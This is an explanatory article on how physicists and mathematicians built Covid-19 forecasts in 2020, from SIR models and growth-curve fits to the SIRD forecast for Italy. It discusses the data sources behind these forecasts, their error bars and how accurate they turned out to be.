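# How physicists and applied mathematicians modelled the Covid-19 outbreak in 2020

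## The outbreak, the case counts and the basic epidemic model

Covid-19 is an infectious disease caused by the coronavirus SARS-CoV-2. It emerged in the Chinese city of Wuhan in December 2019 and spread around the world within about three months. In the first half of 2020, physicists and applied mathematicians, many of them new to the study of disease, published a large number of mathematical models of the outbreak. Most aimed to forecast when infections in a country would peak, when the outbreak would end and how many people would die. Some do little more than fit a curve to the daily case totals, and others simulate travel between cities, but a great many build on three equations that go back to a 1927 paper by William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick.

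### From Wuhan to the first European lockdowns

Xu (2020), in *Timeline*, dates the first known case to 8 December 2019. Wuhan's health commission heard of a first family cluster, three people, on 26 December, and on 31 December China reported a group of pneumonia cases of unknown cause. According to the World Health Organization (WHO) in *Archived: WHO Timeline – COVID-19* (2020), China shared the genetic sequence of the virus on 12 January 2020, Thailand confirmed the first case outside China a day later, and on 22 January a WHO mission stated that there was evidence of transmission between people in Wuhan.

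China closed off Wuhan on 23 January with a travel ban that affected 11 million people (Vespignani, Tian, Dye and colleagues, 2020, *Modelling COVID-19*). On 30 January WHO declared an international emergency and reported 7,818 confirmed cases worldwide, only 82 of them outside China. By 17 February the total had passed 70,000. On 11 March WHO called the outbreak a pandemic.

By then Italy had the worst outbreak outside China. Fanelli and Piazza (2020), in *Analysis and forecast of COVID-19 spreading in China, Italy and France*, date the Italian lockdown to a decree of 8 March. That decree covered only Lombardy and fourteen other provinces, and the government extended it to the whole country the next day. Dehning, Zierenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring change points in the COVID-19 spreading reveals the effectiveness of interventions*, describe three steps in Germany: authorities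 cancelled large public events around 9 March, closed schools and many shops on 16 March, and banned most personal contact outside the home on 23 March. The German contact ban came twelve weeks after the first report from Wuhan. Most of the early forecasts use data from those twelve weeks or the few weeks after them.

### The public numbers

Most of those data came from a map of the outbreak that a team at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore put online on 22 January, showing confirmed cases, recoveries and deaths for every affected country. *An interactive web-based dashboard to track COVID-19 in real time* (Dong, Du and Gardner, 2020) describes how the team collected the data. For the first ten days they entered everything by hand, usually twice a day. When that became unsustainable, they switched to a partly automatic system that took totals every 15 minutes from DXY, a website where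 members of the Chinese medical community collected media and government reports. DXY often lagged for places outside mainland China, so the team kept updating those figures by hand, monitoring Twitter feeds and news services and checking the numbers with local health departments.

Anyone could download the result, at first through Google Sheets and then from GitHub, a site for sharing code and data. In *On COVID-19 Modelling*, the Göttingen mathematician Schaback (2020) called it the only source of comparable figures worldwide. Dehning and colleagues, physicists also in Göttingen, used it for Germany because it was usually a few days ahead of the official German sources.

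The repository holds three series for each country: confirmed cases (C), recoveries (R) and deaths (D). All three are cumulative, so they can only rise, barring corrections. To see whether an outbreak is growing or shrinking, modellers calculate the active cases, C − R − D, which are the people who have tested positive and have neither recovered nor died. Schaback complained that German television reported the three totals but left out the active cases, which he thought the most important figure. Most physicists compared the active cases with the number of infected people in their models. This comparison is rough because official counts miss many infections and some countries hardly recorded recoveries.

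### The SIR model

A compartmental model sorts a population into classes and gives the rates at which people move between them. The simplest one in wide use has three classes. S is the number of susceptible people, who can still catch the disease; I is the number of infected people, who can pass it on; R is the number of removed people, who have recovered and are immune, or have died. (This R is not the R of the Johns Hopkins data, which counts recoveries only.) The three add up to a fixed population N, and they change from day to day like this:

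dS/dt = −β S I / N

dI/dt = β S I / N − γ I

dR/dt = γ I

The left-hand sides are rates of change per day. The right-hand sides contain only two distinct terms, each of which appears twice, because people who leave one class enter the next.

The infection term is β S I / N. The transmission rate β is the number of people one infected person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible. Only a share S/N of the population is susceptible, so one infected person causes β S/N new infections a day, and I infected people cause β S I / N. The removal term is γ I. Each day a fraction γ of the infected stop being infectious, so the mean infectious period is 1/γ days. The model counts recoveries and deaths together because both have the same effect on the spread of the virus, so it cannot give a death rate on its own, as Schaback points out.

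Those two terms rest on several simplifying assumptions: nobody enters or leaves the country, immunity lasts, β and γ stay constant, and, most importantly, everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Fanelli and Piazza compare a country in such a model to a well-stirred chemical reactor, where molecules collide at random and the speed of a reaction depends only on average concentrations. Physicists call this a mean-field description and often try it first on a system with many interacting parts.

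### Growth, doubling and the threshold

At the start of an outbreak of a new disease almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is very nearly 1. The second equation then shrinks to

dI/dt = (β − γ) I

and its solution is exponential growth, I(t) = I(0) exp(g t), with a growth rate g = β − γ. New infections come in at a rate β per infected person, removals go out at a rate γ, and the difference is what compounds. The doubling time T is the time at which exp(g T) equals 2, so T = ln 2 / g, or roughly 0.69 divided by g.

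The same two rates give the basic reproduction number, R0, which is the average number of people one infected person infects in a fully susceptible population. An infected person infects β others a day for an average of 1/γ days, so R0 = β/γ. R0 equals 1 when β = γ, which is also when g = 0. Infections grow if R0 is above 1, and the outbreak dies out if R0 is below 1 because each infected person infects fewer than one other on average.

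Away from the threshold, R0 and g measure different things, though news reports in 2020 often confused them. The speed at which an epidemic grows depends on g, a rate per day, while its eventual size without intervention depends on R0, a pure number. Halving both β and γ leaves R0 unchanged, but the outbreak takes twice as long to double.

Schaback applies this to the doubling times that newspapers printed through March and April. If a government stretches the doubling time from three days to six, the growth rate g halves, and stretching it to twelve days halves g again. However many times the government doubles the doubling time, g stays above zero and infections keep growing exponentially. A longer doubling time slows the growth, but the growth ends only when β falls below γ.

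Real numbers make this more concrete. Dehning and colleagues fitted the SIR model, with a delay between infection and report, to German case counts from 2 to 15 March, before the country's restrictions could show in the data. Their median estimates were β = 0.41 and γ = 0.12 per day. From these:

- The mean infectious period is 1/0.12, a little over eight days.
- R0 is 0.41/0.12, or about 3.4.
- The growth rate is 0.41 − 0.12 = 0.29 per day, which means about a third more infections each day than the day before.
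- The doubling time is 0.69/0.29, or about 2.4 days.

At that pace 100 infections become about 760 in a week, 5,800 in two weeks and 44,000 in three. Halving β to about 0.2 would not stop the growth, because β would still be well above γ, and infections would double about every eight days. β has to fall by about 70% to reach the threshold.

The two weeks of data support some of these figures better than others. The team gave a 95% credible interval of 2.4 to 4.7 for R0, meaning that the true value has a 95% probability of lying in that range, given the data and their starting assumptions. The growth rate is better supported because it can be estimated directly from the rising case count. The value of γ came largely from the team's starting assumptions. Other early outbreaks grew at a similar speed. *Data-Driven Mathematical Modeling Approaches for COVID-19* (Demongeot and Magal, 2023) gives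 a rate of 0.265 per day for the exponential phase in mainland China, a doubling time of 2.6 days.

### Why infections peak

Exponential growth cannot last in a finite population, and the SIR model accounts for this with the factor S/N. As people catch the disease, a growing share of an infected person's contacts are with people who can no longer catch it, so the average number of people each infected person infects falls from R0 to R0 × S/N. When S/N has dropped to 1/R0, that average is 1, new infections balance removals, and I stops rising. The second equation gives the same result, since dI/dt is zero when β S/N = γ. With R0 at 3.4, the peak comes when 29% of the population is still susceptible and 71% has been infected. The infected share at the peak, 1 − 1/R0, is the herd immunity threshold.

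The height of the peak takes one more step. Dividing the first equation by the third removes time from the problem and leaves dS/dR = −R0 S/N. If nearly everyone is susceptible at the start, the solution is S/N = exp(−R0 R/N). Setting S/N to 1/R0 gives the share already removed at the peak, ln(R0)/R0, and whoever is neither susceptible nor removed must be infected:

I/N at the peak = 1 − 1/R0 − ln(R0)/R0

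For the German estimates, this gives about 35% of the population infected at the same time. Schaback's example uses R0 = 4, which gives just over 40%. If one in twenty of those people needs hospital care, the country needs beds for 2% of its population. This demand for beds helps explain why so many modellers in March 2020 wanted to find the peak.

Infections continue after the peak. Each infected person then infects fewer than one other on average, but so many people are already infected that the outbreak runs well beyond the herd immunity threshold before it ends. With R0 at 3.4, about 96% of the population eventually catches the disease.

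The date of the peak is harder to calculate, because it has no simple formula and depends on how many people are infected at the start. Schaback gives a lower bound, based on the fact that infections can never grow faster than exp(g t). In a country of 83 million people, about the size of Germany, with 1,000 infected on day zero and the rates above, the peak cannot come before day 35. The model's actual peak comes later, because growth slows as the peak approaches.

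In the spring of 2020, no country's epidemic peaked because susceptible people were running out. When Schaback looked at the Johns Hopkins figures in May, several countries, including Germany and South Korea, had clearly passed a maximum of active cases, while the susceptible share S/N was still too close to 1 to have had any influence. He attributed the turn to political action, which in the model means a fall in β. A forecaster who fitted the plain SIR model to the rising part of the curve was therefore relying on the depletion of susceptibles to stop the growth, when it had not yet begun to have an effect.

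### Why physicists took it up

The three equations look familiar to anyone with a physics degree. They have the form of a chemical rate law, and the product of S and I makes them nonlinear, so they belong to nonlinear dynamics, the study of systems whose response is not proportional to the input. The threshold at R0 = 1 resembles a phase transition, like the freezing of water, where a small change in conditions changes the state of the whole system. Philip Stamp, a condensed-matter theorist who wrote equations for a forecasting model for the government of British Columbia, said in Physics Today's *COVID-19 pandemic modeling is fraught with uncertainties* (2020), "This is the sort of thing that theoretical physicists do". He added that it lay far from the expertise of most people in medical science.

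Some physicists had also worked on epidemics for many years. In the 1980s Peter Grassberger studied epidemics on lattices, grids on which each site can infect only its neighbours, and found a critical infection rate below which an outbreak stays local. Later models replaced the grids with networks of contacts and travel routes. Alessandro Vespignani, a physicist at Northeastern University in Boston, had built his career on such models, and in 2018 his group published *Charting the Next Pandemic* (Pastore y Piontti, Perra and colleagues), a book on forecasting global outbreaks. He distinguished "peace time" research from work in "war time", when data are scarce and results often need complete revision the next day.

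Newcomers could find the equations in textbooks and download the data. There was also demand for their help. *Getting the most out of maths*, an account by British mathematicians, describes a small community of epidemic modellers that the events of March 2020 pushed to its limits. But members of that community did not welcome every kind of help. In *How you can help with COVID-19 modelling*, a comment for physicists, the mathematical epidemiologist Gog (2020) asked them not to rediscover results that disease modellers had known for decades, in some cases for more than a century. She also asked them not to send their first SIR runs to the local epidemiologist, who already had plenty. She suggested that they sift the many preprints, find out why different models disagreed, and explain to the public what a model cannot do. In Physics World's *COVID research and resources group brings physicists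 together*, an organiser of Covid-19 webinars at the American Physical Society said that many physicists who wanted to help either had no access to data or did not understand the problems of the public data set.

Many people built their own models, and most of this work appeared first on arXiv, a server where researchers post manuscripts before peer review. Much of it was later published in physics and mathematics journals such as *Chaos, Solitons and Fractals*, *Nonlinear Dynamics*, *Chaos* and the *Physical Review* family. The contributors came from varied fields. Wu, Darcet and colleagues (2020), who compared 29 Chinese provinces with the rest of the world in *Generalized logistic growth modeling of the COVID-19 outbreak* (*Nonlinear Dynamics*), worked at institutes of risk analysis, economics and finance. Some editors wanted research of more lasting value. In their call for papers for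 a special issue, *Fundamental Approaches towards Predictive Epidemic Modelling*, Krug, Tang and Zdeborová welcomed studies of Covid-19 only if they made substantial mathematical or conceptual advances.

*Chaos, Solitons and Fractals* had put out a broader call for methods and models to help understand and forecast the pandemic. Its guest editors described the response that September in *Closing editorial* (Boccaletti, Mindlin and colleagues, 2020). They received more than 1,300 submissions in less than four months and had to close the issue early. Referees who knew about epidemics were "completely saturated" with manuscripts of "wildly varying quality", many of which fitted simple compartmental models to the incoming data. The editors accepted about a hundred papers and rejected more than 90% of submissions. They expected some of the accepted papers to age well and others not to hold up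 as people learned more about the virus and the world's reaction to it.

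## Forecasting by fitting a growth curve

The simplest forecasts of 2020 extended a curve fitted to past case counts, without modelling infection. A forecaster plots a country's cumulative confirmed cases, picks a formula whose graph is a stretched S, and adjusts the numbers in the formula, called parameters, until the curve runs close to the points. The curve then continues past the last data point. The level at which it flattens, the plateau, is the forecast of the final total, and the day on which it climbs fastest is the forecast of the peak in new cases. The usual way to adjust the curve is least squares, in which a computer searches for the parameter values that minimise the sum of the squared gaps between curve and data.

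Demongeot and Magal call a formula of this kind phenomenological, meaning that it describes the data but not the mechanism behind them. They fit it to cumulative counts because daily counts fluctuate much more. The smoothness of cumulative counts is partly misleading, because each day's total includes all earlier cases and so carries forward any earlier errors. Ordinary least squares assumes that errors on different days are independent, so the error bars from such fits tend to be too narrow. Wu and colleagues fitted daily new cases instead, which avoids much of this problem.

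### The logistic, Gompertz and Richards curves

In the equations that follow, C is the cumulative number of cases and K is the plateau. The logistic curve, which Pierre Verhulst published in 1838 to describe population growth, obeys

dC/dt = r C (1 − C/K)

While C is small compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and cases grow exponentially at the rate r, which corresponds to the growth rate g of the early SIR model. As cases accumulate the bracket shrinks, and it reaches zero at the plateau. The solution is

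C(t) = K / (1 + A exp(−r t)), with A = K/C(0) − 1

New cases per day peak when C (1 − C/K) is largest, which is at C = K/2, on day ln(A)/r. The decline mirrors the rise. Wu and colleagues note that the curve is a second-order approximation to the growth phase of the SIR model, which gives it some connection with the mechanism of infection.

Benjamin Gompertz published his curve in 1825 to describe human mortality, and biologists later used it for tumours and bacterial colonies. Its equation and solution are

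dC/dt = λ C ln(K/C)

C(t) = K exp(−ln(K/C(0)) exp(−λ t))

In the Gompertz model, the growth rate per existing case is λ ln(K/C), where C is the cumulative number of cases and K is its final plateau. This rate falls by a fixed fraction each day, set by λ. New cases peak when C = K/e, about 37% of the plateau, on day ln(ln(K/C(0)))/λ. The other 63% of cases come after the peak, as new cases fall more slowly than they rose. In *Empirical model for short-time prediction of COVID-19 spreading*, Català, Alonso and colleagues (2020) preferred this curve to the logistic because new cases in many countries rose fast and fell slowly, and because they thought a steadily falling growth rate reasonably described control measures taking effect.

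The Richards curve adds one parameter, α, to the logistic:

dC/dt = r C (1 − (C/K)^α)

The new parameter α determines the value of C/K at which new cases peak. This value is (1 + α)^(−1/α), which is 50% for α = 1, where the equation is the ordinary logistic, and 58% for α = 2. As α shrinks towards zero, the value falls to 37% and the equation becomes the Gompertz equation with λ = rα. Wu and colleagues also used a generalised version that replaces the first C with C^p, where an exponent p below 1 makes early growth slower than exponential.

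The choice of curve affects the forecast even when the forecaster knows that new cases have peaked. If the peak comes when a country has counted 100,000 total cases, the logistic curve implies a final total of 200,000 and the Gompertz curve about 272,000.

### One map for three countries

Fanelli and Piazza arrived at a growth curve by another route. They took the Johns Hopkins series for China, Italy and France from 22 January to 11 March 2020 and plotted each day's count against the count of the day before. They did this for confirmed cases, recoveries and deaths, and found that all the points lay close to a single power law:

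P(n+1) = a P(n)^b, with a = 2.173 and b = 0.928

P(n) is the count on day n. Because b is below 1, the daily growth rate falls as the count rises. The map gives a rate of 56% at 100 cases, 32% at 1,000 and 12% at 10,000.

The authors took the agreement between countries as a sign of some universality in how the epidemic spread, and so as support for simple models that ignore local detail. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because tomorrow's cumulative total is never very far from today's. Any cumulative series therefore lies close to the diagonal on logarithmic axes that span several powers of ten.

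The map is a Gompertz curve in discrete time. To see this, take logarithms:

ln P(n+1) = ln a + b ln P(n)

The plateau K is the count that the map leaves unchanged, so K = a K^b, which gives K = a^(1/(1−b)). Subtracting ln K from both sides of the logarithmic equation shows that the distance between ln P and ln K shrinks by the factor b every day. After n days,

P(n) = K exp(−ln(K/P(0)) b^n)

This is the Gompertz solution with b in place of exp(−λ), so λ is −ln 0.928, or about 0.075 per day. Fanelli and Piazza derived an equivalent formula in an appendix, without mentioning Gompertz.

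With their numbers the plateau, a^(1/(1 − b)), is 2.173^(1/0.072), or about 48,000. If a stays fixed, lowering b by 0.01 to 0.918 reduces the plateau to about 13,000, and raising it by 0.01 to 0.938 increases the plateau to about 273,000. A change of roughly 1% in b therefore divides the forecast by almost four or multiplies it by almost six, because 1 − b is small and the exponent is its reciprocal. On the logarithmic plot, the map is a straight line with slope b, and the plateau is where this line crosses the diagonal. The two lines have nearly the same slope, so a slight tilt in one moves the crossing a long way. In a real fit a and b would change together, which would alter the exact figures, but the crossing would be just as hard to locate.

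The authors described 0.928 as an average and expected the exponents for cases, recoveries and deaths to differ slightly. They wrote that these small differences would make the plateaus differ considerably, since all the exponents lie close to the singularity at b = 1. They told readers not to take the formula's result as the true final value of any of the series. China's count of confirmed cases was already well above 48,000 when they made the fit. They used a compartmental model for their forecasts.

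### Forecasts of the final total

Other physicists did use growth curves to forecast the final total. Castorina, Iorio and Lanteri (2020) fitted the logistic and Gompertz curves to the Johns Hopkins counts up to 29 February in *Data analysis on Coronavirus spreading by macroscopic growth laws*, a manuscript dated 3 March. They argued that detailed models were of limited use while only case numbers were available, and that simple laws often describe a large system well without describing its parts.

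The fits for Italy used eight days of data. The logistic curve gave a final total of 1,618 ± 143 cases and the Gompertz curve 4,724 ± 1,049. By 2 July Italy had 240,760 confirmed cases, according to *Phenomenological Modelling of COVID-19 Epidemics in Sri Lanka, Italy, the United States*. That is about 150 times the logistic forecast and 50 times the Gompertz forecast.

Castorina and colleagues wrote that Italy should end up with the logistic total or less if containment was working, and that the country had to do more if the count followed the higher Gompertz curve. They wanted readers to compare new data with both curves every day and advised keeping strong containment until the trend was clear. The method has some merit as an alarm, because a count that shoots past both plateaus is obviously out of control. But the error bars did not allow for a final total in the hundreds of thousands.

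The method did much better in China, where the team had data from 22 January and the outbreak was nearly over. The logistic plateau was 78,121 ± 1,106, slightly below the 79,251 cases China had already reported, and the Gompertz plateau was 92,213 ± 2,339. China's count on 2 July, 85,263, lies between the two. The two curves differed far more for South Korea, which had ten days of data. The logistic plateau there was 5,419 ± 1,060 and the Gompertz plateau was 35,056 ± 23,775.

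Forecasts for Italy rose as more data became available. *The COVID-19 Infection in Italy* fits a logistic curve to the data up to 30 March, and *Analysis of the SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in Italy* fits a curve to the data up to 10 May. A Gompertz fit by Català and colleagues falls between the two.

| Last day of data | Curve | Forecast of Italy's final total | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 February | Logistic | 1,618 ± 143 | Castorina and colleagues |
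| 29 February | Gompertz | 4,724 ± 1,049 | Castorina and colleagues |
| 30 March | Logistic | 135,000 ± 2,000 | *The COVID-19 Infection in Italy* |
| 29 April | Gompertz | 232,434 | Català and colleagues |
| 10 May | S-shaped curve | 233,606 | *Analysis of the SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in Italy* |

The last two forecasts are within about 4% of the July count, but most of the cases had already occurred by then. On 10 May Italy had 219,070 cases, 91% of the July figure. The logistic forecast of 30 March fell short by more than 100,000 cases, even though its data reached just past the peak in new cases, which the May fit puts at 28 March. Its error bar of 2,000 cases covered only the uncertainty in the fitted parameters, assuming the logistic curve was right. It did not allow for new cases falling more slowly than they rose, as they did in Italy.

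### What the data before the turn leave open

Early case counts are a poor guide to where an epidemic will plateau. Suppose two logistic epidemics both start with 100 cases and grow at r = 0.25 per day, but one levels off at 100,000 cases and the other at 200,000. On day 15 the first has 4,083 cases and the second 4,166, a difference of 2%. On day 20 the difference is 7%. Real counts in March 2020 had larger errors than that, and a fit can also change r slightly to close the gap. The curves separate clearly only around day 28, when daily new cases peak in the smaller epidemic and the totals are about 52,000 and 71,000.

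A curve can therefore fit the data closely and still give a poor forecast. In *Asymptotic estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infection counts and their sensitivity to stochastic perturbation* (2020), Faranda, Castillo and colleagues fitted logistic curves to French data from 4 to 20 March, leaving out days at the start or at the end. Every fit had an R² above 0.99, so each curve accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the counts. But the extrapolations shifted, especially when the team left out the most recent days.

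Alberti and Faranda (2020), in *On the uncertainty of real-time predictions of epidemic growths*, studied how much data a logistic fit needs before its estimates stabilise. They fitted China's counts from 22 January and Italy's from 24 February, using the first 7, 14 and about 30 days of each series. They compared the fitted curves with the counts using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions on a scale from 0 to 1. A gap above the test's threshold means the curve and counts do not match at the 95% level.

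| Data in the fit | Gap for China | Gap for Italy |
|---|---|---|
| First 7 days | 0.750 | 0.825 |
| First 14 days | 0.500 | 0.575 |
| First 30 days or so | 0.100 | 0.350 |
| Threshold | 0.233 | 0.304 |

With 30 days of data, the Chinese fit passed easily because China was already past its peak. Italy's fit to data up to 23 March failed, as did the fits for Lombardy, Marche and Puglia, the three regions examined. The epidemic reached Puglia later, and the authors could not fit a logistic curve to the first two weeks of data there. Adding another week of data brought all the Italian fits below the threshold, but this is weak evidence that the curve can forecast, because the Italian data ended on 2 April and left only three days to predict. The Chinese result is stronger evidence because the counts continued for more than five weeks after the end of the fit.

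Wu and colleagues found much the same with a more flexible curve. They fitted the generalised Richards curve to new cases in mainland China outside Hubei, the province around Wuhan, using only the data up to each of six dates between 23 January and 17 February. For each date they generated 500 artificial epidemics by adding random scatter to the fitted curve. These scenarios varied very widely before the peak, which came around the start of February, and much less afterwards. The early scenarios included what actually happened but tended to overshoot, as one might expect of a curve fitted before the lockdowns had taken effect.

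In general, though, the authors wrote that curves of the logistic family tend to underestimate the final total, so their plateaus are best read as lower bounds. For countries still mid-outbreak, they reported a "positive" scenario with a lower plateau, a "medium" scenario with a higher plateau from a different curve, and a "negative" scenario with no plateau. On 24 July, the forecasts for India implied that the country had already seen 78% of its eventual cases in the positive scenario, or 23% in the medium one. The team marked both estimates for the Philippines and Iran as not reliable. These curves have only one plateau, so they cannot produce a second wave, and the team stopped its regular forecasts when second waves arrived.

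Tovissodé, Lokonon and Glèlè Kakaï (2020) report a more favourable result in *On the use of growth models to understand epidemic outbreaks*. When they fitted a flexible growth curve to Italian data from before the peak, the estimates approached those from the whole series. But they published in October, long after the Italian peak, whereas a forecaster in March had to choose a curve without knowing which shape the epidemic would take.

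### Can the data determine the parameters?

Mathematicians call a parameter structurally identifiable if perfect data would determine its value, and practically identifiable if the available data can. In *Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting*, Liyanage, Chowell and colleagues (2025) checked both properties for several growth curves, including the Gompertz, Richards and generalised Richards curves, assuming that the observer sees only new cases.

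Their method eliminates everything the observer cannot see. Take the simplest curve in their set, dC/dt = r C^p, and write y for new cases per day, y′ for the rate at which y changes and y″ for the rate at which y′ changes. Some algebra removes C and r and leaves

y y″ / (y′)² = 2 − 1/p

The left-hand side contains only observable quantities, so perfect data would determine p, and then r. The paper uses more algebra to show that the parameters of all the growth curves it tests are structurally identifiable.

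With perfect data, any stretch of the curve, however early, would be enough to determine the plateau. In the example of the two logistic epidemics, a 2% difference on day 15 would be more than enough to tell their plateaus apart. Real data make the plateau harder to determine because the equation for p uses y″, and calculating a second derivative from noisy daily counts magnifies the noise.

To test practical identifiability, Liyanage and colleagues fitted the curves to weekly data on mpox, Covid-19 and Ebola. They used the fitted curves to generate 1,000 artificial data sets at each of four noise levels, from 1% to 20%, and fitted the curves again. They found all the parameters practically identifiable. Some of the reported errors are implausibly small. With 20% noise, the Richards fits recovered an mpox plateau of 29,000 to within about two cases. Even if the errors are right, the test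 used series that ran through the peak and the decline, so it supports fitting these curves to a completed wave but not to series that stop before the peak, which is what forecasters had in March 2020.

### A few days ahead

Uncertainty about the plateau matters much less for forecasts a few days ahead. The two logistic epidemics that differ by 2% on day 15 differ by only 7% five days later, even though one will end with twice as many cases. Growth curves are also practical for short-term forecasts because they have few parameters, need only the case count, and can follow a slowdown without specifying its cause. Wu and colleagues argued that more detailed models of transmission can give an "illusion of precision" when nobody yet understands the main processes.

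From 17 March 2020, Català and colleagues published daily forecasts for European countries, using case counts from the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control. For each forecast they fitted a Gompertz curve to the last 15 days of cumulative cases, starting only once a country had passed 100 cases, and extended it by up to five days. The short window excludes data from earlier conditions, such as the weeks before a lockdown. Giving much more weight to the last three days improved the forecasts further, especially near the peak.

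The average error was about 2% for the next day and about 5% for the fifth day. The nominal 99% prediction intervals contained the reported figure about 90% of the time one day ahead and 60% five days ahead, so they were too narrow even for forecasts this short.

A 5% error in a cumulative total is also less impressive than it sounds, because most of the total is already known on the day of the forecast. On 29 April the United Kingdom had 161,145 cases. The team forecast 180,122 for 4 May, and the reported figure was 186,599, an error of 3.5%. But the team had forecast about 19,000 new cases, roughly a quarter fewer than the 25,500 reported. Its forecast for Spain on the same day was much closer, at 219,240 total cases against 219,205 reported. The team regarded its long-range estimates of the plateau and the peak as material for discussion, not as results.

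Wu and colleagues tested their seven-day forecasts. The ones from 17 July were correct, with narrow intervals, for countries in a late stage of their outbreak, but too low for others, including India, Argentina and Israel.

The Barcelona group later forecast further ahead. *Country-report pattern corrections of new cases* (Villanueva, Conesa and colleagues, 2024) used European data from the autumns of 2020 and 2021 and judged the forecasts by new cases, which is a harder test. The group first corrected each country's counts for its weekly reporting rhythm, such as the drop after a weekend, and then fitted a Gompertz curve to two weeks of data. In the 2021 data, more than 90% of the one-week forecasts and close to 80% of the two-week forecasts were within 30% of the reported number. The share of forecasts off by more than half was 1–2% at one week, 3% at two weeks and 10% at three. The group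 achieved this accuracy partly by discarding about a fifth of its forecasts, those that changed a great deal after a small change in the model's settings, such as the number of days in the fit.

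## Forecasting by fitting a compartmental model

Like a growth curve, a compartmental model can forecast a peak and a final total, but it derives them from a description of how people catch the disease and recover. To calibrate the model, the forecaster looks for the rates of infection and removal at which its output follows the official counts. The forecaster then runs the model past the last day of data. One calibrated model gives both the number of people ill on any day and the number of deaths.

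Fanelli and Piazza's forecast for Italy is a well-known example, with 787 Scopus citations according to the University of Florence's record of the article. Their day-lag map turned out to be a Gompertz curve. They published the forecast twice, the second time with four more days of data, and comparing the two versions shows how much a few days could change the result.

### From the equations to a forecast

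Modellers choose the compartments first, because a model can forecast only the groups it counts separately. Fanelli and Piazza wanted to forecast deaths, so they used a SIRD model, which splits the removed class of the SIR model into people who have recovered (R) and people who have died (D).

The forecaster then decides which official figures each class should match. Fanelli and Piazza simultaneously matched I to the active cases, R to the recoveries and D to the deaths in the Johns Hopkins data. Nobody counts susceptible people, so the susceptible class has no series to match.

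The model also needs a starting day and starting values. Italy's count barely moved at first, presumably because the testing rate was low, so the authors started the Italian model 20 days after 22 January, with the three infections then on record and no recoveries or deaths. In China the outbreak was well under way by 22 January and the reported starting values looked too low, so they fitted those values as well. Keeping the reported values and moving the start of the outbreak back by 30 days gave an identical fit, so the Chinese data were equally consistent with a larger early outbreak and an older one.

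A computer then searches for the best parameters, usually by least squares, as with a growth curve, but it must solve the equations again for each set of trial values. Fanelli and Piazza used differential evolution, an algorithm that keeps a collection of candidate solutions, mixes them at random and retains the better ones. They ran it 30 times because the randomness can make separate runs end at slightly different values.

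The equations are easy to solve numerically. Cooper, Mondal and Antonopoulos (2020), in *A SIR model assumption for the spread of COVID-19 in different communities*, used Euler's method, which is the simplest. It calculates the rates of change at one moment, holds them constant for 0.04 days, updates the size of every class and repeats. Continuing the calculation past the last data point gives the forecast.

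Some mathematicians wanted a formula to replace this step-by-step calculation, but the SIR equations have no solution that expresses I as an elementary function of time. Barlow and Weinstein derived a very close approximation in *Accurate closed-form solution of the SIR epidemic model* (2020). They started from a power series that describes the early epidemic but becomes inaccurate later, and modified it so that it also has the correct exponential decay at late times. The formula adds no parameters and makes the model quick to evaluate, but it cannot improve a forecast because it gives the same curve as Euler's method with small enough steps.

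### The SIRD forecast for Italy

Fanelli and Piazza's equations are

dS/dt = −r S I

dI/dt = r S I − (a + d) I

dR/dt = a I

dD/dt = d I

Each day a fraction a of the infected recover and a fraction d die, so a + d is the removal rate γ. The infection rate r is the transmission rate β divided by S0, the number of people in the model. The computer estimated r, a, d and S0.

Estimating S0 is a big departure from the textbook SIR model, where the population is simply that of the country. Fanelli and Piazza's model contains only the part of the population "that will eventually get sick", and the computer has to work out how many people that is. From the data up to 11 March it arrived at 23,030, or about one Italian in 2,600. The other values were r = 0.0000146, a = 0.0213 and d = 0.0145 per day. From these:

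- The transmission rate β is 0.336 per day.
- The removal rate γ is 0.036 per day, which means that people stay infected for 28 days on average.
- R0 is about 9.4.
- The growth rate is 0.30 per day, a doubling time of 2.3 days.

The growth rate is almost the same as the 0.29 that Dehning and colleagues found for Germany, but R0 is nearly three times theirs. The difference comes from the removal rate, γ, which implies an unrealistically long infectious period of 28 days on average. Because the authors matched I to the active cases, their γ measures how quickly officials recorded patients as recovered or dead, which could be weeks after they had stopped being infectious.

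The forecast's main figures follow almost directly from these values. In an SIR model with an R0 of 9.4, 65.5% of the population is infected at the peak. For a pool of 23,030, that is about 15,000 active cases, which matches the published figure. Nearly everyone in the pool eventually catches the disease, and a share d/(a + d) of them, or 40%, die. This gives 9,300 deaths, which also matches the published figure. The authors called that number "consistent with figures typical of seasonal flu epidemics", but the abstract of the journal version omits this comparison.

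Both the peak and the death toll are therefore fixed fractions of S0. With R0 this high, S0 nearly equals the final number of cases, so it plays the same role as the plateau K in a growth curve. Although the equations describe infection, the size of the epidemic is still estimated by judging where a rising curve is about to bend.

The 40% death share also needs explaining, since nobody thought Covid-19 killed two in five of the people it infected. The authors assumed that official counts caught only 10–20% of infections and put the apparent mortality in Italy at 3–7%. Two months later, Carletti, Fanelli and Piazza (2020), in *COVID-19*, used 1.2%. Part of the excess arises because many of the patients who will recover are still ill while an outbreak is growing fast, so deaths make up an unusually large share of the closed cases. The SIRD model treats this share as a constant of the disease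 and applies it to everyone who falls ill later.

### Four more days of data

The journal version used data up to 15 March. It still forecast a peak around 21 March, but raised the number of active cases at the peak from 15,000 to 26,000 and the final number of deaths from 9,300 to 18,000. Both numbers rose because the pool grew from 23,030 to 41,300.

The transmission rate, r S0, fell only 3%, from 0.336 to 0.326 per day, while S0 rose by 79%. Rising case counts are enough to estimate r S0 closely, but S0, like the plateau of a growth curve, stays uncertain until the growth slows.

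The peak date stayed the same for a different reason. Infections that double every 2.3 days need only another 2.3 days to fill a pool twice as large, so a 79% larger pool delays the peak by about two days, too little to change an estimate like "around 21 March". Fanelli and Piazza had already written in the first version that S0 might rise as more data came in, and that the peak would then come only modestly later. Exponential growth would have kept the date steady from one fit to the next whether or not the model was good.

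The authors gave the first pool as 23,030 ± 80 and the second as 41,300 ± 200. The estimates differ by more than 200 times the first margin of error. The margins are standard deviations across the 30 runs of the search algorithm, all on the same data and with the same model, so a small margin shows that the algorithm kept finding the same best fit. They don't measure the uncertainty of a forecast, because they leave out the errors in the counts, the chance that a somewhat different pool would fit almost as well, and the possibility that the model is wrong.

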